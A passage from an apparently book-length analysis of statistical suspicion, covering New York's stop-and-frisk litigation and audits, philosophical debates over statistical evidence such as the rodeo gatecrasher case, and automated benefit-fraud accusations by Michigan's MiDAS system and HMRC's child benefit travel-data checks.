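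He also warns leaders not to purge so hard that they are left with only "competent schemers". In the table, 8,392 loyal employees remain at the laboratory, so the warning is not literally true here, but the two remaining spies are the ones who passed. If they passed by luck, a second round of tests would catch 1.6 of them on average and fail about 1,340 more loyal employees, or roughly 840 for each spy caught. If they passed because they are calm or well trained, the second round would catch neither of them and fail about as many loyal employees.

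A purge may also prompt loyal scientists to resign if they resent the tests and can easily find other work, whereas spies have a reason to stay. A purge at the strict cut-off leaves eight spies. If about one in five of the loyal employees then resigned, spies would again make up one in 1,000 of the staff.

Leaders can reduce the danger without working out who is disloyal. In 2002 a commission on security at the Energy Department's laboratories, led by the former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, recommended that the department test fewer people and change its management and technology to make spying harder to do and easier to detect. A limit on how many files one person can copy, for instance, hinders even a spy who can pass every polygraph test.

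## Stop and frisk in New York: what counts as grounds to suspect one person

From 2006 the Department of Energy needed a specific cause to give most of its staff a polygraph test. American police have worked under a similar rule since 1968, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Terry v. Ohio* that an officer who stops someone in the street must base the stop on specific facts about that person. New York's police made 4.4 million such stops between January 2004 and June 2012. People agreed that some New Yorkers carried illegal guns, but disagreed about how much an officer had to know about the person he stopped and whether statistics about other people could count.

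### The Terry test

In 1963 a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, watched two men take turns walking past the same shop window and peering in. They made about a dozen trips and talked with a third man. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped all three, patted down their clothes and found revolvers on two of them. One of those two, John Terry, argued that the search was illegal because McFadden did not have enough evidence to arrest him. The Supreme Court upheld Terry's conviction by eight votes to one. Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule* reproduces the opinion.

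The law now has a separate test for each step an officer takes, as Judge Shira Scheindlin explains in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013). To stop someone, the officer must reasonably suspect that the person has committed a crime, is committing one or is about to, and must be able to state the facts behind the suspicion. A hunch is not enough, but the evidence can fall well short of making guilt more likely than not. To frisk the person, which means patting down the outer clothing, the officer must reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. To reach into a pocket for a weapon, the officer must have reason to think there is one in it.

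Courts have never turned reasonable suspicion into a percentage. They consider all the facts together, which is also the right way to use Bayes' rule when the signs are related. Many innocent people look into a shop window, but few keep returning to it and confer with their companions in between. McFadden had strong evidence because the whole pattern was rare among innocent people.

Officers need no grounds to ask someone a question, as long as a reasonable person would feel free to walk away. The watch rule's one-minute question would therefore be lawful if residents could ignore it.

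### "Furtive movements"

New York officers recorded each stop on a form called the UF-250, ticking boxes to give their reasons. Some of the reasons were fairly specific, such as carrying a pry bar in plain view. The two that officers ticked most often between 2004 and 2009 were much vaguer. Excluding stops that began with a radio call, officers ticked "furtive movements" on 42% of the forms and a box for areas with a high incidence of the suspected crime on 55%.

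Two officers told the court what they understood by "furtive movements." One said these could include changing direction, fidgeting, looking over one's shoulder, adjusting a belt and getting a little nervous. The other described someone who sits on a bench outside a building, goes into the lobby and quickly comes out again. A man waiting for a friend might do most of these things in ten minutes, and a sign that so many innocent people show cannot have a high likelihood ratio.

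The "high crime area" box on the stop form gave little information, because officers ticked it about 55% of the time regardless of the area's crime rate. One officer testified that he regarded his entire precinct as a high-crime area. Some officers also filled in the form by habit. In one three-month sample, Officer Edgar Gonzalez ticked the same four boxes on 99% of his forms.

Stops were 18% more likely to lead to an arrest when officers did not tick "furtive movements", and 22% more likely when they did not tick "high crime area". Officers may have ticked these vague boxes when they had little other reason for a stop, since an officer who had just watched a drug deal did not need them. The figures therefore do not prove that people who move furtively are more likely to be innocent than everyone else. The comparison also covers only people officers had already stopped, just as the airport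 records covered only passengers officers had already referred.

### What the stops found

Scheindlin heard the case without a jury in 2013. Black and Hispanic New Yorkers had sued the city, asking it to reform stop and frisk rather than abolish it. Both sides accepted the following figures from the police department's forms.

| Outcome, January 2004 to June 2012 | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Officers frisked the person | 52% of stops |
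| They found a weapon | 1.5% of frisks |
| They seized a gun | 0.1% of stops |
| They made an arrest | 6% of stops |
| They issued a summons | 6% of stops |
| They took no further action | 88% of stops |

Officers found a gun in about one of every 1,000 stops, a much higher rate than one saboteur in 33,333 punishments, and a stop is a much lighter burden than a punishment. But officers made 686,000 stops in 2011, up from 314,000 in 2004, and they recorded using force in more than a fifth of their stops of black and Hispanic people. Scheindlin accepted that any one stop is a limited intrusion, but she called each one "a demeaning and humiliating experience".

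The judge thought that even the 12% of stops leading to an arrest or a summons overstated the officers' success. An officer who stops a man on suspicion of carrying a gun and gives him a summons for drinking in public has not confirmed the suspicion. The city replied that the other 88% of stops included successes too, because a stop can interrupt a crime before it happens, for example when a man is looking over a house he means to burgle. The judge did not doubt that this sometimes happened, but the city had not produced one example of a lawful stop that prevented a crime without giving the officer grounds for an arrest.

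Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia University professor and the plaintiffs' expert, used the boxes to estimate how many stops lacked reasonable suspicion. He treated some boxes, such as "casing" a victim or location, as sufficient by themselves. Others, including furtive movements, needed a second box. By this method, about 6% of the stops, or at least 200,000, were apparently unjustified. The city argued that 6% was too small a share to amount to a policy. Scheindlin considered it a rough minimum, because Fagan had counted a stop as lawful whenever both "furtive movements" and "high crime area" were ticked, even if the officer had ticked them for a man who looked over his shoulder in a district the officer thought was rough.

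The two sides also disagreed about race. Black and Hispanic people made up 87% of those stopped in 2011 and 2012, compared with about half of the city's population. The city's experts said this was to be expected, because about 83% of known crime suspects were black or Hispanic. Scheindlin rejected this comparison. Nearly nine in ten of the people stopped had been let go without even a summons, and she saw no reason to expect innocent people to resemble crime suspects rather than their own neighbours. After allowing for local crime rates, Fagan still found that police made more stops where more black and Hispanic people lived.

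In August 2013 Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the city's use of stop and frisk had violated the constitutional bans on unreasonable searches and racial discrimination. The police may not target a whole racial group because of what some of its members do. The government had disregarded that principle when it removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942. A federal appeals court took Scheindlin off the case that autumn, saying she appeared partial, but a new mayor dropped the city's appeal and accepted a court-appointed monitor.

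### The chance of finding a weapon

Fagan's method depends on a judgement about which boxes are good reasons for a stop. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice*, asked instead how likely each stop had been to turn up a weapon. From 2.9 million stops between 2008 and 2012, they took the roughly 760,000 in which the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon. Their outcome is easy to check, because the person either had a weapon or did not.

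Researchers fitted a statistical model to about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010, using only what the officer could have known before each stop, such as the time and place, the person's appearance, the boxes ticked and how often nearby stops had found weapons the year before. The model then estimated the chance of a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012, which had not been used to fit it. Its accuracy index was 0.83, on the scale where a perfect polygraph would score 1. Its percentages were also realistic, since officers had found weapons in about 5% of the stops to which it gave a 5% chance.

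Officers found a weapon in 3% of these stops, but 43% of the stops had no more than a 1% chance of turning one up. The weapons were usually knives, and 95% of the stops had less than a 1% chance of turning up a gun.

The model could also rank the stops by how likely they were to turn up a weapon. The top 6% produced half of the weapons, and the top 58% produced 90% of them. The last column of the table is calculated from these shares and the 3% average.

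| Stops, ranked by the chance of a weapon | Share of all weapons found | Stops for each weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Best 6% | 50% | 4 |
| Next 52% | 40% | 43 |
| Last 42% | 10% | 140 |

Police could therefore have given up more than 120,000 stops over two years and still found nine tenths of the weapons. A stop in the best group had about a one in four chance of finding a weapon, which makes it easy to defend as reasonable, but in the last group the chance was below 1%. The 3% average hides this difference, so a court that asked only whether stop and frisk "worked" would have been judging two very different practices as one.

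An officer cannot run a model with thousands of terms in his head, so Goel and colleagues reduced it to a checklist. A suspicious object scores three points, while a suspicious bulge and the sights or sounds of crime score one each. The officer makes the stop if the total reaches the area's threshold. With this rule, 8% of the stops would have found half of the weapons. The points come from the results of earlier stops, whereas the Justice Department never explained where the points on its gang checklist came from. When the researchers calculated the weights from the data, "furtive movements" got a weight of zero.

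The model was trained only on people whom officers had chosen to stop, so an officer can use it to decide which suspicions to drop, but not whom else to suspect. An officer may also have noticed something that the form had no place for. The researchers reply that the law requires him to be able to state his reasons, and that the department designed the form to record them. They also concede that a 1% chance may be ten or more times the rate among New Yorkers in general. Some of the weakest stops may therefore have rested on real evidence, just as watch checking is real evidence of sabotage, but it was very little evidence for detaining someone.

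Officers found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped on suspicion of carrying one, and on 2.5% of the black people. Much of the gap arose because police stopped people on weaker grounds in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, where many residents were black or Hispanic. But according to the model, officers would still have found weapons on 3.8% of white people stopped in the same circumstances as the black people. Officers therefore seem to have required less evidence to stop a black person, although the model's results do not show whether the reason was prejudice or honest error.

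### Did the stops keep guns at home?

The city used stops to deter people from carrying guns as well as to find guns. Michael Bloomberg, mayor until the end of 2013, argued that frequent stops made carrying a gun too risky. If he was right, a low hit rate could be a sign of success, because people who expected a search would have left their guns at home. One police official reportedly went further and said that officers should stop young black and Hispanic men to make them afraid of being searched at any time. Scheindlin called the goal of deterring crime laudable but the method unconstitutional. She refused to decide whether stops reduced crime, because an unconstitutional practice is illegal even if it works.

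The hit rate cannot show whether the stops deterred people from carrying guns, because officers would also find few guns if they were stopping the wrong people. A better test came when the stops ended. If fear of a search had been keeping guns off the streets, people should have started carrying them again, and shootings should have risen.

Stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon fell from 33,683 in the last four months of 2012 to 3,985 in the same months of 2013. The share of these stops that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%, so officers found more than two fifths as many weapons with 88% fewer stops. The change lasted, and between 2014 and 2017 officers found weapons in 6.5% of frisks, compared with 1.5% before, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Stop and Frisk in the de Blasio Era* (2019). They found about a quarter as many weapons a year as before, from about a twentieth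 as many frisks.

A higher hit rate could mean that officers had become more selective, or that more people were carrying weapons. The murder figures make the second explanation less likely. Recorded murders fell from 515 in 2011 to 292 in 2017, while reported stops fell by about 98%. Murders rose to 488 in 2021, but stops had been rare for years by then, and murders had also risen sharply across the country during the pandemic.

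This is good evidence against the claim that the city needed hundreds of thousands of stops a year to stay safe. It does not show that stops had no effect, since murder might have fallen even faster with more of them. Weisburd, Wooditch and colleagues found in *Do Stop, Question, and Frisk Practices Deter Crime?* (2016) that stops modestly reduced crime close to where police made them. In *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests in New York City* (2016), MacDonald, Fagan and Geller studied districts that had received extra officers. Crime fell there, but only the increase in stops based on strong signs of a crime was associated with the fall. The much larger increase in stops for vaguely suspicious behaviour had no measurable effect. Fagan had testified against the city, but the finding fits the pattern in the Goel study, in which a small share of the stops accounted for most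 of the weapons found.

### The police under a monitor

Denerstein, the lawyer who now monitors the department for the court, wrote in her *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026) that it had yet to reach substantial compliance after twelve years. Her later report, *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein 2026), covers the last three months of 2025. Her team judged 91% of the stops it audited to be lawful, along with 76% of the frisks and 75% of the searches. The results depended heavily on how the stop began.

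| How the stop began | Lawful stops | Lawful frisks | Lawful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radio call after someone rang the authorities | 95% | 88% | 84% |
| A victim or witness spoke to the officer | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| The officer's own observation | 83% | 63% | 57% |

Only nine frisks and 14 searches followed a report from a victim or witness, so those percentages are rough. The difference between radio calls and officers' own observations is more reliable. A caller supplies specific facts about someone, while an officer acting alone may have only an impression that the person seems suspicious.

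The audit also gives some support to the legal test. Officers made an arrest after 38% of the lawful stops, which they could justify with specific facts, and after 5% of the unlawful ones. Overall, about 35% of the audited stops ended in arrest, compared with 6% in the years before the ruling.

That improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the audit covers only stops that officers reported. Officers have the least reason to report an illegal stop that turned up nothing. In a separate check of 38 stops, Denerstein's team found no report for seven. She estimates that almost 10,000 stops went unreported in 2025 (Lau, 2026, *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*).

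Lane (2026), in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*, reports that 17% of stops by special units looking for illegal guns and other street crime were unlawful, compared with 6% for other officers. About one in five of the units' stops led to an arrest, compared with more than four in ten for other officers. The units' officers no longer just tick a box for furtive movements, but the court monitor found stock phrases such as "nervous manner" and "rectangular bulge" in reports of quite different encounters. A police spokesperson pointed out that the number of stops had dropped since the lawsuits and accepted that there was more to do.

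A rule that officers must give specific facts does little if nobody checks whether the facts are true. In the late 2025 audit, supervisors judged 2% of the stops unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 9% unlawful.

### The gatecrasher

The Terry test requires facts about the individual, while the Goel study estimates a person's chance of having a weapon from what happened to other people. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether evidence about other people can replace facts about the individual. Much of the debate starts from an example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen.

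A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The other 501 climbed over the fence. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organisers pick one spectator and sue him for the price of admission. Most people think he should win, even though the chance that he is a gatecrasher is 50.1% and a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely true than false. If that chance were enough for him to lose, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

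The difficulty remains under a higher standard of proof. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 climbed the fence and the state prosecutes all 1,000. Each has a 99% chance of being guilty, well above the 91% that follows from Blackstone's ratio. Under the action threshold, the state should convict everyone, yet a conviction still seems wrong when the only evidence against a man is that he was sitting in the stands.

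### Evidence about this person

Several philosophers have tried to explain what statistical evidence lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that evidence must have the right causal connection to what the defendant did. If a guard testifies that she saw him climb the fence, his climbing it caused her testimony. A count of the spectators without tickets has no such connection to him in particular.

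In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher called evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the defendant been innocent. If the man at the rodeo had paid, the guard would probably not have said that she saw him climb the fence. But 989 others would still have climbed it, so the statistical case against him would be almost the same. They thought courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not for its own sake. A man outside the rodeo who knows that the court will punish every spectator has no reason to pay, because he will be punished either way. The watch rule has the same defect, since a resident who checks the time gains nothing by not being a saboteur.

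In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), Martin Smith tests evidence by whether the defendant's innocence would need explaining. If the guard says she saw him climb but he didn't, something must have gone wrong, such as a lie or bad light. If he is one of the ten who paid, that needs no explanation, because somebody had to be one of them.

DNA evidence is a hard case for these views. Courts convict on it, even though a laboratory's report may be a statistic about other people, such as that one person in a billion would match the sample by chance. Thomson could answer that the defendant caused the match by touching the fence, and Enoch and his colleagues could answer that there would almost certainly have been no match if he had stayed away. Smith's test is harder to reconcile with these convictions, because two people can share a DNA profile by coincidence without anything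 having gone wrong.

### Is all evidence statistical?

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejected the distinction, arguing that supposedly individual evidence also depends on generalisations. A court believes the guard because people with good eyesight who see someone in daylight are usually right. McFadden inferred a robbery from how robbers generally behave. On this view, "furtive movements" was a poor reason because the generalisation behind it was weak, and a better-supported one would have been a better reason.

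Schauer's argument is a problem for his opponents. Suppose that identifications like the guard's are right nine times in ten. If a court convicts on them, one in ten of the people it punishes will be innocent, compared with one in 100 if it convicts the whole rodeo. Someone who accepts the guard's word but rejects the count is therefore choosing more wrongful convictions for each correct one. The best answer is probably the point about incentives, that relying on the guard at least gives people a reason to pay, although this does little for an innocent man she has misidentified.

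Someone who accepts statistical grounds for suspicion can still reject some of them. Schauer thought racial profiling was wrong because it used race, not because it was profiling, so he could agree with much of Scheindlin's ruling without agreeing that suspicion must be individual.

### Searching and punishing

The disagreement matters less for searches than for punishment. What an officer finds in a man's pocket depends on what that man is carrying, so even a search based on a statistic can produce the kind of evidence that Thomson, Enoch and Smith want. Their arguments are mainly about verdicts, and they could allow police to use the Goel checklist to decide whom to search. Schauer could allow it more readily, provided that the chance of finding a weapon was high enough to justify the burden on the person searched.

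The law is stricter than either view requires, because it demands facts about the person even for a brief stop. One reason is that a man can avoid suspicion by not pacing in front of a shop window, but if the main evidence is his age and address, he cannot easily avoid it and may face the same search every week. The Supreme Court does allow police to stop drivers without suspicion at drunk-driving checkpoints, where everyone on the road shares a short delay, but not at checkpoints for fighting crime in general.

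Under the individual view, statistics alone can never justify punishment. Even if 99% of the men in a building carried illegal guns, a court could not convict one of them without evidence that he had a gun. Schauer's view could allow that conviction, though a court might still refuse in order to make prosecutors look for better evidence. The police in New York never had statistics nearly that strong. In the best 6% of the stops that Goel and colleagues studied, about three people in four had no weapon, so both views would allow many of those searches, but neither would allow a conviction without a search.

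The plaintiffs in Floyd also relied on statistics, because no court could try 4.4 million stops one by one. Goel, Perelman and Shroff argue in *Combatting Police Discrimination* that judges should treat stops as a programme and become more comfortable with statistical proof. Such proof is easier to accept against a city than against an officer. The gap between 2.5% and 3.8% is evidence that the police as a whole stopped black people on weaker suspicion, and it can justify an order to change how they work, but it cannot show that a particular officer treated black people this way. An officer who faces dismissal can fairly ask for evidence about his own stops, which body cameras can now often provide.

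## Automated accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan and Britain

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system that could accuse people of fraud without any official looking at their cases. Ten years later, the British tax authority stopped child benefit for almost 24,000 families because of gaps in their travel records. Benefit fraud and error are far more common than terrorism or espionage, and a substantial minority of the accusations in both schemes were correct, but both agencies acted on them before checking them.

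### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared wages reported by employers with what people had said when they claimed benefits. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. It used "logic trees", fixed rules under which a given answer always led to the same result. A typical case went through these stages:

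1. MiDAS found a mismatch, such as wages in weeks when the person had claimed benefits.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, with a deadline of 14 days on paper or 10 days online.
3. If the person missed the deadline, the rules produced a finding that he had intentionally misled the agency. Some answers led to the same finding, even if he said he had not given false information on purpose.
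4. MiDAS sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the amount overpaid.
5. If the person neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it had his tax refunds seized. If they did not cover the debt, the agency took money from his wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not judge, so the rules treated a failure to respond as proof of intent. Agency staff sometimes decided whether there was fraud instead, but they applied the same rules.

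The mismatch could come from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency sometimes spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Spreading her $6,000 over 13 weeks gives about $462 a week, so she seems to have hidden wages in seven weeks when she earned nothing. One claimant, Khadija Cole, supposedly earned exactly $733.45 every week for three months.

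A consulting company, CSG, had recommended this averaging when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. A claimant's silence could therefore count against her twice, first as a reason to average her wages and then as proof that she had lied about them. The gang checklist similarly counted related signs more than once.

CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, but it recommended that an examiner review each decision. It said the questionnaire should explain the accusation and make clear that answering was required. The agency's new form did neither.

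Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Ten months later the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. In May 2015 it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She later admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming anything. Deleting them was careless, but it was poor evidence that she had committed fraud two years earlier.

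### The state's review

Michigan's first review, whose results were announced in December 2016, found that 93% of the findings examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 out of 22,427. News reports often repeat the 93%, but it covers only some of the cases that the computer decided alone. The final results, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were less extreme.

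| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Human involvement seems to have helped, although the cases that reached an investigator may have been different to begin with. More than two in five findings were still wrong when an investigator was involved.

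The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. In others, the agency had misjudged when the person earned the wages because it relied on the employer's quarterly figures. MiDAS therefore often flagged claims that did have something wrong with them, and its usual mistake was to treat the problem as a sign of dishonesty.

### Two different error rates

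About 70% of the reviewed accusations were wrong, so the hit rate was about 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent claims that led to an accusation. The review counted only accusations, so it doesn't show how many innocent claims MiDAS checked, which is needed to calculate that rate. The table shows the rate for three assumed totals.

| Innocent claims checked | Wrong accusations | False-positive rate | Share of accusations that were wrong |
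|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 44,100 | 8.8% | 70% |
| 1 million | 44,100 | 4.4% | 70% |
| 5 million | 44,100 | 0.9% | 70% |

In the last row, an official could truthfully say that MiDAS made no accusation on more than 99% of innocent claims, even though seven in ten of its accusations were wrong. The second figure would matter more to someone who had just been accused.

A low false-positive rate also produces many accusations when an agency checks many people. If n is the number of innocent people checked and q the false-positive rate, the expected number of false accusations is n × q. As Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, sets out, the chance of at least one is

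1 − (1 − q)^n

provided that the errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the results are as follows.

| Innocent people checked | False accusations expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If an agency's check wrongly accuses one in every 1,000 innocent people, the agency should expect about ten accusations from 10,000 honest claims, and it has only about a one in 22,000 chance of making none. Finding ten suspected frauds among 10,000 claims is therefore no evidence that any fraud occurred.

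Checking each person in many ways has a similar effect. Pollanen imagines a system that compares people with 1,000 suspicious indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. Because the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, it would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. If the 15 indicators were chosen in advance, an innocent person's chance of matching them all would be about one in 30 decillion.

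### The missing return journeys

British parents can usually claim child benefit if they live in the country and have a child under 16. A family may have no contact with HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, between the child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so HMRC can keep paying the benefit for years after the family has emigrated. To find such families, HMRC asked the Home Office to compare child benefit claimants with airline records.

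*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes the pilot that HMRC ran between March and December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC removed 79 from the list for reasons such as death, and another 527 because payroll records suggested they still worked in Britain. It suspended payments to the other 3,656 and eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible.

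Because the pilot started with a random sample, it gives both error rates. HMRC investigated 4,183 matches and found that 1,938 of the claimants were eligible, so 46% of the matches were wrong. If nearly everyone the Home Office did not match was eligible, those 1,938 were only about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample. The travel records were therefore much better evidence than a glance at a watch, with a likelihood ratio of about 100 if they identified every family that had left. Nearly half of the matches were still wrong because only about one claimant in 90 turned out to be ineligible in this way.

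Before the wider rollout, HMRC assessed that the scheme would affect less than 1% of eligible recipients, which it described as a small proportion. At the pilot's rate, the scheme would affect about 67,000 of 6.9 million families.

The records misled HMRC for several reasons. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so someone who cancels at the last minute can appear to have left. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a mother who did not board because her child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Home Office used only flight records, so people who flew out and returned by ferry or train seemed never to have come back. Michael Boylan's family returned this way from an Easter holiday in France, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across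 the UK*. People in Northern Ireland often flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border, where nobody recorded their return.

### From the pilot to the rollout

HMRC began the rollout in August 2025 and had suspended payments to 23,794 families by the end of October. It had made three changes since the pilot. It moved the payroll check to the end of the process because experienced staff were not available and it thought the check too difficult for temporary workers. For travel to most European countries, it sent people a 14-page form with 73 questions. It also searched five years of travel records instead of one, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only afterwards.

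A search that covers more years gives each family more chances to have a missing record. If 1% of eligible families had a false absence in any one year, and the years were independent, about 5% would have at least one over five years. The real effect may have been smaller, since HMRC saw no rise in the rate of matches.

The lack of a full payroll check caused more obvious harm. When HMRC ran a simpler version that autumn, it restored payments to 5,327 families, more than a fifth of those whose payments it had suspended. The full check might have prevented most of these families from losing their payments.

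Northern Ireland had the worst results. Of the 826 families HMRC investigated there, 744, or 90%, were eligible. The pilot could probably have revealed this problem if someone had counted the Northern Irish cases separately. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that an HMRC official told MPs the pilot had probably covered only about 140 such cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But if 90% of those were also eligible, there would have been about 126 wrong matches, compared with 64 at the pilot's overall rate, and that difference is far too large to be chance.

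### How many families were entitled?

In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had restored payments to 17,048 families, or 71%. In March it reduced the number of eligible families to 13,700, after finding that it had included some cases it screened out without opening an enquiry. The latest figures are in Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to a parliamentary committee.

| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
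|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to 27 July) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

The share found ineligible rose fivefold between December and February because of the order in which HMRC closed the cases. Eligible families had lost money and could often prove their eligibility quickly. Many of the others never replied, and HMRC waited before deciding against them. In January about 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not responded to letters or calls, and HMRC assumed they had left the country.

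The final 39% therefore depends partly on treating silence as evidence, as Michigan did. Silence was stronger evidence in Britain. A family that has emigrated may never see a letter sent to its old address, while a family still at home has a reason to ask why its payments have stopped. Suppose 90% of the families that left fail to reply, compared with 10% of those still in Britain. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises a 50% chance that a family has left to 90%. In Michigan, many innocent people had moved house or stopped checking their accounts when they found work, so silence may have been nearly as common among the innocent as among the guilty.

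Some British families who did not reply were still entitled to the money. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants later overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. HMRC probably also judged some ineligible families to be eligible. From the autumn of 2025 it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, and the National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence.

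### The agencies' case

Both agencies had a real problem to solve. HMRC estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of child benefit spending. It calculated that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had projected a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually expects at least £3 from such work. In Michigan, the law professor Steve Gray, who helped people challenge the agency, accepted that computers were cheaper and more consistent than human examiners. But he told Michigan Public (2015) that the state had "cast too big a net".

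HMRC also had a reasonable argument against the obvious alternative of asking every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time. If each of the 6.9 million families spent five minutes on this, they would spend 575,000 hours in total. The 14,400 eligible families in the first rollout would spend 144,000 hours collecting documents, even if each needed ten hours. Families who missed a universal form could also lose money by mistake.

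This is a good argument for making enquiries, but not for stopping payments first. A family with two children receives about £195 a month at 2026–27 rates. At that rate, paying all 9,300 ineligible families for one more month while HMRC waited for an answer would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million it expected to save. HMRC could also have tried to recover that money.

HMRC suspended about 1.55 eligible families for each ineligible one. Under the action threshold, suspending everyone at once does less harm only if paying an ineligible family for an extra month is at least 1.55 times as bad as cutting off an eligible one. That is hard to believe, since the sums are the same and the eligible family may need the money for food. The case for immediate suspension was stronger in the pilot, where 61% of the suspended families were ineligible and the ratio of eligible to ineligible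 families was about 0.63.

Limited budgets explain some of the shortcuts, but the shortcuts also created extra work. HMRC moved the payroll check because it lacked trained staff, and then had to train staff anyway, run the check on open cases and handle more than 22,500 calls.

### Who has to prove what

An agency that accuses someone of fraud normally has to prove it. Michigan reversed this burden of proof by finding claimants guilty if they didn't answer a questionnaire. The questionnaire gave no facts about the accusation, so even those who replied had to guess what to disprove. Proving a lack of intent is also difficult, since an honest mistake on a form looks the same as a lie.

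HMRC's reversal of the burden of proof was milder but deliberate. An internal document obtained by The Detail said suspending payments would protect public funds while "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". HMRC stressed that staff, not computers, made the decisions. But staff started from a travel record the department knew was unreliable, and the family had to show the record was wrong.

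There are good reasons to ask claimants for some evidence. A family living in Leeds can find a payslip or a school letter much more easily than an official can establish where the family lives. Benefits also differ from criminal cases because claimants have to show that they qualify. A request for information is a light burden if the payments continue and the questions are simple. It is much heavier if the family has already lost its income, has to answer 73 questions and must prove that it did not take a flight.

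In many cases the government already had the evidence. HMRC could have answered its question about the 5,327 families from its own payroll records. This would not work for everyone, because the records do not cover people who are self-employed or live on benefits.

### Few people appeal

Officials in Michigan argued in court that the right to appeal gave claimants enough protection. According to the agency's figures, claimants appealed 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total, and left 62,784 unchallenged. About 70% of the unchallenged findings were wrong. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the errors.

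Failing to appeal was therefore weak evidence of guilt. Some people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund, after the 30 days to appeal had passed. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good reason. Two of the five plaintiffs in Cahoo's case, Michelle Davison and Hyon Pak, eventually won late appeals.

Two others, Kristen Mendyk and Khadija Cole, admitted fraud in settlements with the agency while they were bankrupt. They may have been guilty, but the penalties gave even an innocent person a reason to settle. The agency had charged Mendyk more than $32,000, and she settled for $6,793.70. She agreed that she had reported the wrong wages but told the court it was a mistake.

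HMRC cited low numbers of complaints and compensation payments as a sign of how claimants had fared. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, or about £63 each. Claimants had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, so these numbers, like the number of appeals in Michigan, are a doubtful measure of harm.

### The harm before correction

In Michigan the errors lasted for years. The agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud in August 2015 but kept collecting debts. A settlement in *Zynda v. Arwood*, another federal case, then required it to suspend collection and review the findings. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). A later law forbids findings of fraud based only on discrepancies a computer identified.

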